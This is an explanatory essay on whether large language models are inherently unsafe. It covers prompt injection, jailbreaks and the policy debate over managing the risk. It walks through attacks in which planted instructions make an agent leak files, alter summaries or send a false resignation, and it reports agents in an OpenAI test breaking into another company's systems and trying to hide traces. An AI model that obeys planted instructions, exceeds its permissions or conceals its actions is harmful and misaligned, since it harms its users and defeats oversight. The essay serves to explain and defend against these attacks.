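# Are large language models unsafe by default? Deployment benefits and residual security risks

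## What "unsafe by default" can mean

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a text and predicts, a small piece at a time, how it continues. LLMs power chatbots, and companies now also build them into email programs, web browsers and programming tools, where the model's output can trigger actions by other software. These models often process text written by strangers, such as a web page or an email, and no developer can yet guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in that text.

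People who work on LLM security disagree about how serious the risks are. Some see them as ordinary risks of a powerful technology, which planning and security measures can reduce to an acceptable level. Others consider LLMs hazardous as built and as shipped, or "unsafe by default". That phrase can mean at least three separate claims, about how developers train models, the settings that products ship with, or the design of LLMs as such. Telling these claims apart requires some knowledge of how an LLM application works.

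### One growing text

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software engineers, explains that a chat with an LLM is a single document that keeps getting longer, although it looks like an exchange between two parties. The user adds text, the model adds a fitting continuation, and the user adds more.

The document that the model continues comes from several sources. The application's developer usually supplies instructions first, such as what the assistant is for and what it should decline to discuss. The user's request follows, and if it calls for outside material, the application fetches that material and pastes it in. OpenAI publishes the exact format for its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. Each piece of text becomes a message labeled system, developer, user, assistant or tool. Special markers show where each message begins and ends, and software joins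 the messages into one string. The labels also determine which instructions take priority in a conflict. System messages outrank developer messages, developer messages outrank user messages, and tool output comes last. The format only marks this ranking, so the model has to apply it.

An agent is an LLM connected to tools it can act with, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the developer's message describes a weather service. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model writes a short message to the service containing the city's name, then stops. Ordinary software picks up that message, runs the lookup and appends the result to the document under the tool's label. The model then runs again on the longer document and writes either an answer or another tool call. This repeats until the model ends its turn. Some calls do more than look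 up information. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse.

When a language model is used to send an email, it only writes text that other software treats as a command to send one. Any passage in a document the model reads can influence that text, regardless of who wrote the passage.

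### A mail assistant and a hostile message

Suppose a company gives its staff an office assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the company's files and can send mail. An employee asks it to summarise the messages that arrived overnight. The application combines the developer's instructions, her request and the text of twelve messages. One message, from a stranger, looks like a query about an invoice but also contains a paragraph telling the assistant to find a certain contract in the company's files and mail it to an outside address.

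If the model treats that paragraph like a request from the employee, it writes a file search. The software runs the search and gives the model the contract. The model writes an email containing the contract, and the software sends it. The employee gets her summary and may notice nothing. Nobody has stolen a password or exploited a programming error, and every tool has stayed within its permissions.

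Security engineers have long called this pattern the confused deputy. Someone who lacks the authority to do something tricks a program that has it into acting for them. The stranger had no right to search the files, but the assistant did. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to judge the worst case by what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

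The theft depends on three conditions that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The mail assistant meets all three because its job requires them. It could not leak the contract if it had no way to send data out, but outgoing channels are easy to overlook. *Agentic AI and Security* points out that loading an image from a web address can send data to whoever runs the site, because the address can contain the data.

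The obvious remedy is to have the assistant never obey text it finds in email, and OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar rule. Under that rule, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority, and the model should ignore any instructions in them unless someone with authority has delegated authority to them. Such delegation is common in office work. "Do what Priya asks in her last message" is a reasonable request, and it makes a sentence in her email an instruction to follow. Whether the model should act on that sentence then depends on what the employee wanted, which the model can't determine from the wording of the email.

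### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The stranger's message is a prompt injection, which is text that an outsider places in an LLM's input and that makes the model follow the outsider's instructions. A jailbreak is a request that the user words so that the model gives help it was trained to refuse. The employee would be attempting a jailbreak if she herself wanted a convincing fraudulent email and presented the request as a fiction exercise. The hostile instructions in a jailbreak come from the user, whereas in a prompt injection they come from an outsider, and the user is usually honest and often the victim.

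OpenAI's Model Spec separates the two in a similar way. It lists a model misled by a third party under "misaligned goals", along with innocent misunderstandings such as deleting all the files when the user only wanted a tidier desktop. It puts harmful instructions from users or developers under a different heading, because in those cases the model's developer has to choose between serving the user and preventing harm.

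Usage in the field is looser than this. Willison's definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, depend on how the application assembles its text. He uses "prompt injection" only for attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted text to untrusted text, and "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety filters inside the model. A user who types something that overrides the developer's instructions is therefore also performing prompt injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, likewise recognise direct injection by the user, and call it indirect injection when the instructions arrive in a document, web page or email. They add that a jailbreak can be a kind of prompt injection or the goal of one. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, a HackAPrompt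 author admits that he misunderstood the difference when he wrote that paper, which is itself about such attacks.

For the mail assistant, the narrow sense, an outsider's text, is the useful one because it isolates the case in which a careful and honest user still comes to harm. It also helps readers avoid reading too much into test results. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise requests for dangerous help, but mailing a contract is an ordinary task that employees request every day. A model could refuse nearly every request for a bomb recipe and still forward the contract on an outsider's instructions. The harm also depends on what the model can access. As Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe, the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

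### Three claims in one phrase

"Unsafe by default" can mean that a model has no protection unless its developer trains it in (the training claim). A language model can continue any text, but it needs further training to behave as an assistant, refuse some requests and rank instructions by their source. OpenAI reports that models it trained on tasks with conflicting instructions became more robust to prompt injections in tool outputs. Protection is weaker where such training has not been applied. OpenAI warns developers who use gpt-oss not to show users the model's intermediate reasoning, because it did not train that reasoning to the same safety standards as the final answers. Safeguards can also weaken later, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list fine-tuning, meaning additional training on new material, among the possible causes.

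The claim that a model's internal safeguards come from training is hard to dispute, but how much protection that training provides remains an open question. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so the Spec's rule about text without authority described an aim that the models only partly met.

The settings claim is that a product's default configuration, meaning the settings, permissions and safeguards a user gets without changing anything, is risky. For the mail assistant, the risk depends on whether it can send a message without the employee's approval, and whether it searches one folder or all the company's files. *Agentic AI and Security* made the settings claim in October 2025, stating that most LLM tools had full access to the user's machine by default, with imperfect attempts at blocking risky behaviour. Such a statement needs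 a date because a product's maker can change the defaults in the next update, subject to any legal duties.

According to the design claim, LLMs have a weakness that no setting removes. David C argues that current LLMs enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, because they only predict the next piece of text. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data as data, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish between the two. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way that SQL injection, a comparable attack on databases, can be. He qualifies this with "very possible" and "a good chance", so it is an expert judgement rather than a proof.

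Measurements of models' internal activity provide some evidence for the design claim. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on the labels on messages or on how the text sounds. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in every role label, so that only the label differed, and trained small classifiers, known as probes, to detect the label from the model's internal activity. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but carried a tool label. The probes assigned the true label a probability of about 20% at most, which showed that style had outweighed the label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

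That is good evidence that labels do not work as a boundary in the models tested, and it explains why a model might treat a message that sounds like the employee as hers. It does not rule out that a different way of training or building a model could make the labels work.

For any given product, each claim can be true while the other two are false. For example, the training claim is true of an LLM that has had no safety training and runs on a computer with no network connection, where one person types every word it receives. But it has no permissions that anyone could set badly, and outsiders can't exploit the missing boundary because none of their text reaches the model. A writing aid with a well-trained model might also take in only its owner's words, but its maker may have set it to publish every draft at a public web address. Its only fault is that setting, which the owner can change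 with a click.

The mail assistant shows that the design claim can hold on its own. Even if the assistant has a well-trained model and cautious settings, so that it searches only one folder and sends nothing without approval, a stranger's message can still affect its summary. The message might cause the model to leave out a complaint or report a false account number for a payment, and an employee who relies on the summary will act on it. The only setting that would prevent this stops the assistant from reading outside mail, which removes most of its usefulness.

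The distinction between these claims matters because different people can address them. A model's developer can answer the training claim with better training and test results. A product's maker or a company's administrator can answer the settings claim by changing the settings. If the design claim is right, neither will be enough. The remaining options are containment, which means limiting what a compromised model can do through rules enforced outside it, and keeping LLMs out of some jobs altogether. David C accepts that a system may be a poor use for an LLM if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

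### What engineers mean by "safe"

In engineering, a product can be safe and still carry some risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write product standards, defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". A tolerable risk is one that society accepts in a given context according to its current values. Every product contains hazards, so some risk always remains, and the guide calls the everyday reading of "safe" as free from danger a misunderstanding. Under this definition, a demonstration that someone can still trick an LLM does not by itself show that the product is unsafe.

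The same guide defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The hazard in the mail assistant is that the model may follow instructions in a stranger's message while it has access to files and outgoing mail. The risk depends on how often hostile messages arrive, how often the model follows them, whether anyone can stop the resulting email before it is sent, and what the files contain. A florist and a law firm using the same assistant would face the same hazard, but their risks could be very different.

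ISO/IEC define harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, which doesn't clearly cover a leaked contract. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which is identical to the international standard ISO 31073, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This broader definition covers lost secrets and broken agreements, as well as effects an organisation would welcome.

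The *Inherent Risk* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as the risk an organisation faces when management has taken no direct action to alter its severity. NIST's *residual risk* entry defines that term as the portion that remains after security measures. For the mail assistant, inherent risk is what the company would face if it switched the assistant on without safeguards, and residual risk is what it faces after narrowing the file access and requiring approval for outgoing mail. Inherent risk is easily confused with the design claim, which is about a weakness that stays in the model whatever safeguards surround it. Good safeguards may reduce an inherent risk in NIST's sense to almost nothing. Because the technology is so new, it is also relevant that the Indian edition of the ISO standard says residual risk can include risks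 nobody has identified.

ISO/IEC also rank the ways of reducing risk. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, and then information for users, because even good guards can fail and people do not always follow instructions. An assistant that has no means of sending mail is an example of safer design, an approval step is a guard, and a warning on a help page is information. If the design claim holds, nobody can make the model itself inherently safe, so the safer design has to come from the system around it.

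Some risk will remain, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and notes that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. A company that tested the assistant, restricted its access, kept logs and then chose to go ahead has accepted the residual risk in this sense. An employee whose mail program turned the assistant on in an overnight update she never read about is exposed to the risk but has not accepted it.

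## The case that the risks are ordinary and manageable

Some experts accept that attackers can trick LLMs but think companies and governments already know, broadly, how to handle the risk. The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean minor. In an interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said that he is no AI sceptic and expects AI to transform mental work over decades.

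The essay's discussions of accidents and misuse bear on LLM security, though most of it is about other topics, such as jobs and superintelligence. Prompt injection resembles both accidents and misuse. An outsider acts with ill intent, as in misuse, but the system that does the damage belongs to an honest company, as in an accident.

### Accidents and misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor put the main responsibility for preventing accidents on the companies that develop and deploy AI. They expect market forces to make those companies careful in many cases, and they want safety regulation where market forces are not enough. In their example of self-driving cars, Waymo, which by their account has a strong safety culture, leads the field. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving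 unit. They think poor safety helped cause these failures, though a handful of companies is a small sample.

They also describe how market pressure has failed to correct social media companies, which have arguably neglected the safety of the algorithms that choose what people see. One reason is that harm from a social media feed is harder to trace to the product than harm from a car crash. Harm from an LLM agent could be easy or hard to trace. If the agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will know whom to blame. If it leaks a contract while producing a good summary of the morning's mail, the company may never connect the leak to the agent, and the supplier would lose no sales.

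Narayanan and Kapoor look for methods between leaving safety decisions to the model and having a person approve every action. In most settings, requiring approval for every action cancels the benefit of automation, so the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. The methods they list include auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designs that make actions reversible. They also borrow the cybersecurity principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. A company could apply all this to the mail assistant described earlier without relying on the model to recognise an attack. The assistant might search only one folder, hold each outgoing message for ten minutes so that the employee can cancel it, and shut down if it tries to send fifty at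 once.

In their argument about misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that training models to refuse harmful requests is "extremely brittle". They expect it to stay that way, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. In their example, an attacker uses AI to scan social media profiles, pick a target at a large company, write a persuasive email, and exploit the account once the employee has given away a password. They say that none of these steps is inherently malicious. That is hard to accept of exploiting the account, but it is true of writing the email. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish phishing from marketing, because only the attacker's own software contains the plan.

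They would therefore put the main defences "downstream" of the model, where the attack arrives. Mail filters can catch suspicious messages, browsers can block malicious sites, operating systems can prevent unauthorised access, and companies can train their staff. Security engineers developed these defences against human attackers, and the proposal is to strengthen them against attackers who use AI.

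People can hold this view without believing that the models are secure. They can accept the training claim and even the design claim, but still deny that safety has to come from the model.

### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay as one of the best and wisest pieces he had seen about AI, and then asked what would follow if it was wrong. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) grants that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up and normally set off an arms race between offence and defence. He is less sure that AI will follow this pattern.

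Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* By their account, he argues that AI has risks that emerge unexpectedly and that even its developers do not know about, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling products the government considers too dangerous.

Their reply separates two arguments that readers had often treated as one. They forecast slow economic change because organisations take time to adopt a technology. Attackers can skip that process, as the authors concede, so slow adoption gives no protection against them. Their argument about misuse relies instead on the offence-defence balance (whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability) and on resilience, which they define as "the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm".

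They treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree. Extraordinary measures tend to be precautionary, restricting an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm; to burden people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse; and to bypass normal government processes, for instance through emergency declarations or executive orders. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They rank voluntary testing of models before release fairly low on this scale and call US export controls on chips modest. They mainly object to a regime in which the government decides which models anyone may release.

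A law that required AI agents to ask before sending email would also score low. It would be somewhat precautionary, but it would apply to the makers of the product that does the damage, and a legislature could pass it in the usual way. The case against extraordinary intervention therefore doesn't apply to safer default settings.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite the history of computing as evidence that resilience works. Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, caused billions of dollars in damage. Software makers responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, automating their testing and getting better at distributing patches. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers.

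Automated bug-finding tools are a closer parallel to today's models. Fuzzers feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, and symbolic execution engines work through a program's possible paths. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, yet they became core defensive tools. Organisations concerned with defence paid for much of the work, and defenders have deeper access to the systems under test than attackers do.

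The authors cite encryption as an example of the drawbacks of restriction. The US government put export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the foundation of online banking and shopping.

These cases support the argument unevenly. The encryption case is evidence about the downsides of restrictions, not about whether defences work. On worms, the authors admit that attackers had the advantage for a while and that teenagers brought down leading websites. They also think government action to improve security would plausibly have reduced the harm.

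Worms commonly exploit a particular error in a program, and patching that error stops them. If the design claim is right, a prompt injection against the mail assistant doesn't depend on an error that can be patched. The part of the old response to worms that still applies is limiting what a compromised program can reach.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restricting access would work. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so withholding a model delays access to its capabilities by only months. They see some value in this delay because defenders could use it to prepare. But to extend it, governments would have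 to restrict open-weight models and even remote access to capable ones, and the policy could collapse if someone found a much cheaper way to train a model.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to LLM security in general, the case rests on four premises:

1. Every general-purpose technology brings new kinds of attack, and societies have adapted to them.
2. Defenders can use the new tools as well as attackers can.
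3. Nobody demands perfect security of other systems, or of employees, whom attackers can also deceive.
4. Withholding the technology has costs.

The conclusion is that organisations should use LLMs with sensible safeguards and governments should strengthen defences before they restrict models. The premises about history, defenders and costs are empirical, so evidence could overturn them. The premise about perfect security is partly a judgement about what people should demand, but also depends on a factual comparison between agents and people.

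Societies adapted to earlier technologies, but the claim that they will also adapt to AI is a prediction. Thompson objects to that prediction because precedent may not apply to a capability that surprises its own developers. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that resilience does not require foresight, since a hospital with good backups can recover its records whether a person, a worm or an AI agent destroyed them. This is a good answer when AI does familiar damage in new ways, but it is weaker when nobody has prepared for the damage.

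In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) himself limited the claim, calling the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating cycle. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028.

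In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) listed what they had got wrong in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, and been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

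The misplaced confidence in companies most weakens their argument about accidents, which relied on companies having good reason to be careful. They say that known methods would have prevented the break-in and that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately. They now want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, although in 2025 they worried that liability could discourage development. They still think the framework holds up. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and the public learned of their behaviour while they were far from causing serious harm, which fits the original expectation that dangers appear gradually.

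### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, a November 2026 editorial, gives the optimistic reading. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and researchers access to a specialised model, which they used to find more than 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. A tool that Microsoft tested on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, took an average of 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw. Google's analysts reported that the number of flaws disclosed each month roughly doubled in the first half of the year, but that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of them.

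The editors' figures on repairs are much worse. One study found that companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting last year, and many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical ones. Slow or incomplete repairs help attackers, who can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders gain nothing until they install the patch.

*Will AI Break the Internet?*, a post about a November 2026 Guardian article, draws a far more pessimistic conclusion from the same gap. It argues that frontier models find and exploit flaws faster than the world can fix them, and it calls for a freeze on frontier AI development. According to the post, apparent amateurs have recently used AI to break into more than 100 companies, for as little as $50 each. Google's 0.2% figure covers only the first half of the year, so it may not reflect these attacks.

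The two sides interpret the same outages differently. The Guardian article warns that the rush to patch can cause disruption. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* (2026) accepts that hurried patches caused some of November's outages, at banks and at the US National Security Agency, but calls them growing pains. It argues that AI had found the flaws being patched, and that leaving them open could have led to something worse.

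In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) judges that attackers have the advantage and may keep it for some time. Their tools are similar to the defenders', so they are likely to find the same flaws and use them before patches reach users. He mentions that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox but does not treat this as typical, because Firefox's maker had early access to the model.

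AI might also help by rewriting old software in safer programming languages. Rescorla cites Bun, a program that its developers rewrote in Rust with AI in less than two weeks. He is unsure how much security such rewrites add, because engineers can't easily review that much new code. Kapoor and Narayanan have moved somewhat towards his view. In September they said it was plausible that AI agents would upset the balance in cybersecurity, and that the evidence, though uncertain, justified urgent action.

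All of this concerns LLMs as tools for attacking or defending other software, and has less bearing on weaknesses in LLM applications themselves. Defenders can use LLMs here too. OpenAI uses one to find prompt injections that work on its browser agent, then trains the agent to resist them. But finding a hostile email that works doesn't identify a faulty line of code to fix, and an attacker can reword the email and try again.

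### Scams and fallible colleagues

OpenAI, among others, compares agents to people. Its Atlas browser includes an agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI likened prompt injection to scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving something away) and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The company hopes users will eventually be able to trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

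This standard is sensible. Companies give employees access to mailboxes and bank accounts knowing that a clever fraudster will fool some of them, so they require a second signature on large payments and restrict who can open which files. If fraudsters could fool an agent no more often than they fool a careful employee, and the agent worked under the same limits, a company that accepts the risk with employees would have trouble explaining why it rejects the risk of using the agent.

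OpenAI's post gives no rates for agents or for people, so it doesn't show whether any agent meets that standard. It does describe a demonstration in which an agent failed in a way that would be odd for a colleague. A user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. People who fall for scams usually believe a plausible story. An agent's mistakes are harder to anticipate because, as Rescorla explains, nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave on a new input, even one very similar to its training inputs.

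Agents also differ from employees in how widely a single attack can work. A trick that fools one employee may not work on the next, but wording that works on a popular model may work at every company that uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this danger to the worms that targeted Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and use it to argue against policies that leave only a few companies making models. It is an equally good reason not to treat an agent as one more fallible employee.

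The comparison with scams can also seem to shift responsibility to users. Advice about scams mostly addresses the people who might fall for them, and OpenAI likewise ends its post by telling users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Many people want an agent for that sort of job. The ISO/IEC guide ranks advice to users last among the ways of reducing risk.

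OpenAI could reply that it does not leave everything to users. It had retrained the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it, and the agent is designed to ask for confirmation before it sends an email or completes a purchase. Those are real protections, but a confirmation request helps only if the user reads it, and people who approve many requests a day tend to stop reading. The view that the risks are manageable does not depend on shifting the burden to users. Narayanan and Kapoor place it mainly on the companies that develop and deploy AI, and a court or regulator could accept the comparison with scams and still do the same.

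### What withholding the technology costs

Narayanan and Kapoor identify several drawbacks to restricting access to capable models. Defenders would lose useful tools, while determined attackers could train their own models. Fewer companies would make models, and only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. People would also lose the models' ordinary benefits.

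The authors do not think that anyone can settle the matter by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but they see no comparable record or precise model for AI catastrophes. They add that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost to restrictions either. This is a fair objection to confident forecasts of disaster, but it also means that their own preference for resilience is a matter of judgement.

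The argument that restrictions sacrifice useful features is strong against a ban but weaker against smaller measures, because a company that lets the assistant read mail but not send it still gets its summaries. Seeing the risks as manageable also doesn't require anyone to adopt AI quickly. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* takes this view and advises technology managers to be patient so that they can learn from early adopters' mistakes.

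### Who would do the managing

A risk can be manageable even if nobody is managing it. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their reply to Thompson that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and face real risk. They consider Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing for such institutions, and rewards for people who find flaws in products made outside the technology industry.

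They doubt that governments will act without pressure. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they call the US government's record on it "underwhelming". As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They suspect that restrictions on AI companies are attractive partly because the executive branch can impose them on its own.

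The argument has a serious weakness because the authors judge restriction by how governments would probably carry it out, with demands that grow over time, but judge resilience by what it could achieve if governments paid for it. Their best reply is that restrictions will eventually fail, and that the damage will be greater if nobody has built other defences by then. That is a reason to fund resilience whatever else governments do, but it gives little help this year to a hospital with no security staff.

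Rescorla accepts the view's main conclusion but shares little of its optimism. He calls AI technologies "far too powerful to abandon". Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he wants to manage misuse by dealing with its downstream effects, because skilled attackers can use open-weight models. He also thinks government money and guidance could do a lot for critical systems and widely used open-source software, much of which has very little funding.

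He is much stricter about agents than OpenAI is. He advises treating the model as "maximally malicious" and asking how much damage it could do with its permissions. This assumption, which nobody would make about a trusted colleague, covers a dishonest supplier, a badly worded request and a hostile email. Cybersecurity agencies in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave similar advice in May 2026. In a passage quoted by the security company Sysdig, they tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for it.

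Rescorla regards containment as a partial solution, because a hidden instruction can still distort what the agent writes, such as its review of a paper. He expects even minimal safety and security for agents to take substantial work, and an acceptable level to take years. Programmers and office workers are already using agents.

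## The case that LLMs are hazardous as built

In March 2023, when few people yet depended on LLMs, the security researcher Kai Greshake warned companies against connecting them to email, search and office software. His *The Dark Side of LLMs* was the first full statement of the view that the models themselves are the hazard. He called LLMs "unsafe until we can mitigate injections" and wrote that nobody knew how.

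Once models began to read web pages, they could receive instructions from people other than the user they served, contrary to what developers had assumed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, could read whatever page the user had open in a test version of the Edge browser. As far as Greshake could tell from outside, a separate filter checked what users typed and what Bing answered. It did not check web pages, so instructions planted on a page reached the model. Users could also get forbidden text past the filter by encoding it, because only the model could decode it.

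He and his colleagues also built a test assistant with web search and a memory. A short planted text could send it to another page that held the rest of the attack. Planted instructions saved in its memory took effect again later, and they could spread through any channel the assistant could use, such as email. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, wrote code with security holes when the researchers planted hostile documentation for a software library. Even without an attacker, Bing started imitating an injection that extracted users' names after it read a VICE news article describing the attack.

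Experts carried out these demonstrations on models that are now several generations old. The demonstrations show which kinds of attack are possible, but not how often the same attacks would succeed today. Whether the problem will last depends on why the attacks worked.

### Why SQL injection has a cure

David C's comparison with databases, made for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is the clearest explanation of the cause. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname, and a careless programmer has the site paste whatever the customer types into an SQL command. An ordinary surname causes no trouble. But if the customer types a fragment of SQL, the database receives a single command, cannot distinguish the customer's text from the rest, and runs all of it. An attacker can use that one field to copy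 or alter the entire database.

A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command separate from what the customer types. The program gives the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database interprets the command before filling in the placeholder. It then treats whatever the customer typed only as a value, which it can compare with the surnames on file but can't run, so nobody has to recognise an attack or keep a list of forbidden phrases.

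LLMs have no equivalent of the placeholder. David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction. The system can label the CV as data, but the model still predicts the next token (a small piece of text) from the label, the recruiter's request and the CV together.

The difficulty comes from interpreting language, not just from a missing feature. A database can look up a surname without interpreting it, but a model can't score a CV unless the words in the CV affect the score. Developers want the model to treat those words as evidence, not commands, but ordinary language doesn't clearly separate the two. For example, "Please contact me only by phone" is both a fact about the candidate and an instruction.

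For this reason David C prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. A program that fetches files for many users, for example, can check before each action whether the user who asked has permission. That check depends on knowing who asked, and when the mail assistant's model writes a file search, nothing in the search shows whether it came from the employee's request or the stranger's paragraph.

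He mentions one remedy, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Once an LLM reads text from some party, it keeps only the privileges that party has, on the assumption that any later request may come from them. The mail assistant would lose access to the company's files as soon as it opened the stranger's message. This restores the old permission check, but outside the model, and makes the assistant less useful.

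Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build LLMs into most of their applications.

After years of avoidable losses, society learned to live with databases, largely by getting programmers to use a fix that worked. Kapoor and Narayanan could count this history as a success for adaptation, but developers of LLM applications have no such fix to adopt.

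### Can a filter recognise every attack?

If the model can't keep instructions and data apart, another program might inspect the text first and remove the attacks, but Greshake used Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in the theory of computation, to argue that no such filter can be perfect. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack, such as producing a certain password for at least one input. For any such property, no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the program has it.

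He treats text as a kind of program. An LLM can carry out any computation, he argues, so the language it reads is as powerful as a programming language. Whether a text is malicious depends on what it makes the model do, so no filter can catch every malicious text without carrying out the same computation that might do the harm. For example, a filter can't decipher an encrypted passage without the key, but the model may have the key.

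The first step is an idealisation, because Rice's theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory and time, whereas a model reads a limited amount of text and writes a limited answer. An agent that runs for days and keeps its own notes is closer to the ideal machine than a chatbot is. A company could run the model on each email with its tools disconnected and see what it tries to do. This would add to the cost, the model might behave differently on the second run, and somebody would still have to judge whether the attempted action was wanted. These practical problems are serious, but they don't follow from the theorem.

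Even for the ideal machine, the theorem implies only that every filter will be wrong about some inputs. It sets no error rate, so a filter that missed one attack in a billion would be as consistent with it as one that missed half. A filter can also make all its mistakes by blocking harmless messages. One that passed only messages consisting of a date and an order number would block nearly all legitimate mail but leave an attacker almost no means of attack.

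Greshake anticipated part of this objection. He granted that researchers regularly make progress on undecidable problems because they deal with the programs people write, not all possible programs. But he replied that an attacker will deliberately choose the unfavourable cases. This is a better argument than the theorem, because a filter's average performance on ordinary mail gives little assurance against an attacker who keeps sending variations until one gets through. Only testing can establish how many variations that takes.

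The theorem doesn't rule out containment either. A very simple program can check whether a recipient is on the company's list of approved addresses, even though no program can decide whether an arbitrary text is malicious. Companies have always used ordinary software under a similar limit, since no virus scanner can recognise every harmful program.

Some developers propose a second LLM as the filter. Greshake objects that a weak model will miss the attack, while a model strong enough to detect it may follow its instructions and pass on hostile text of its own. This objection is weaker if the second model can only answer yes or no, because the worst it can do is give the wrong answer, and the attacker has to fool both models with the same message.

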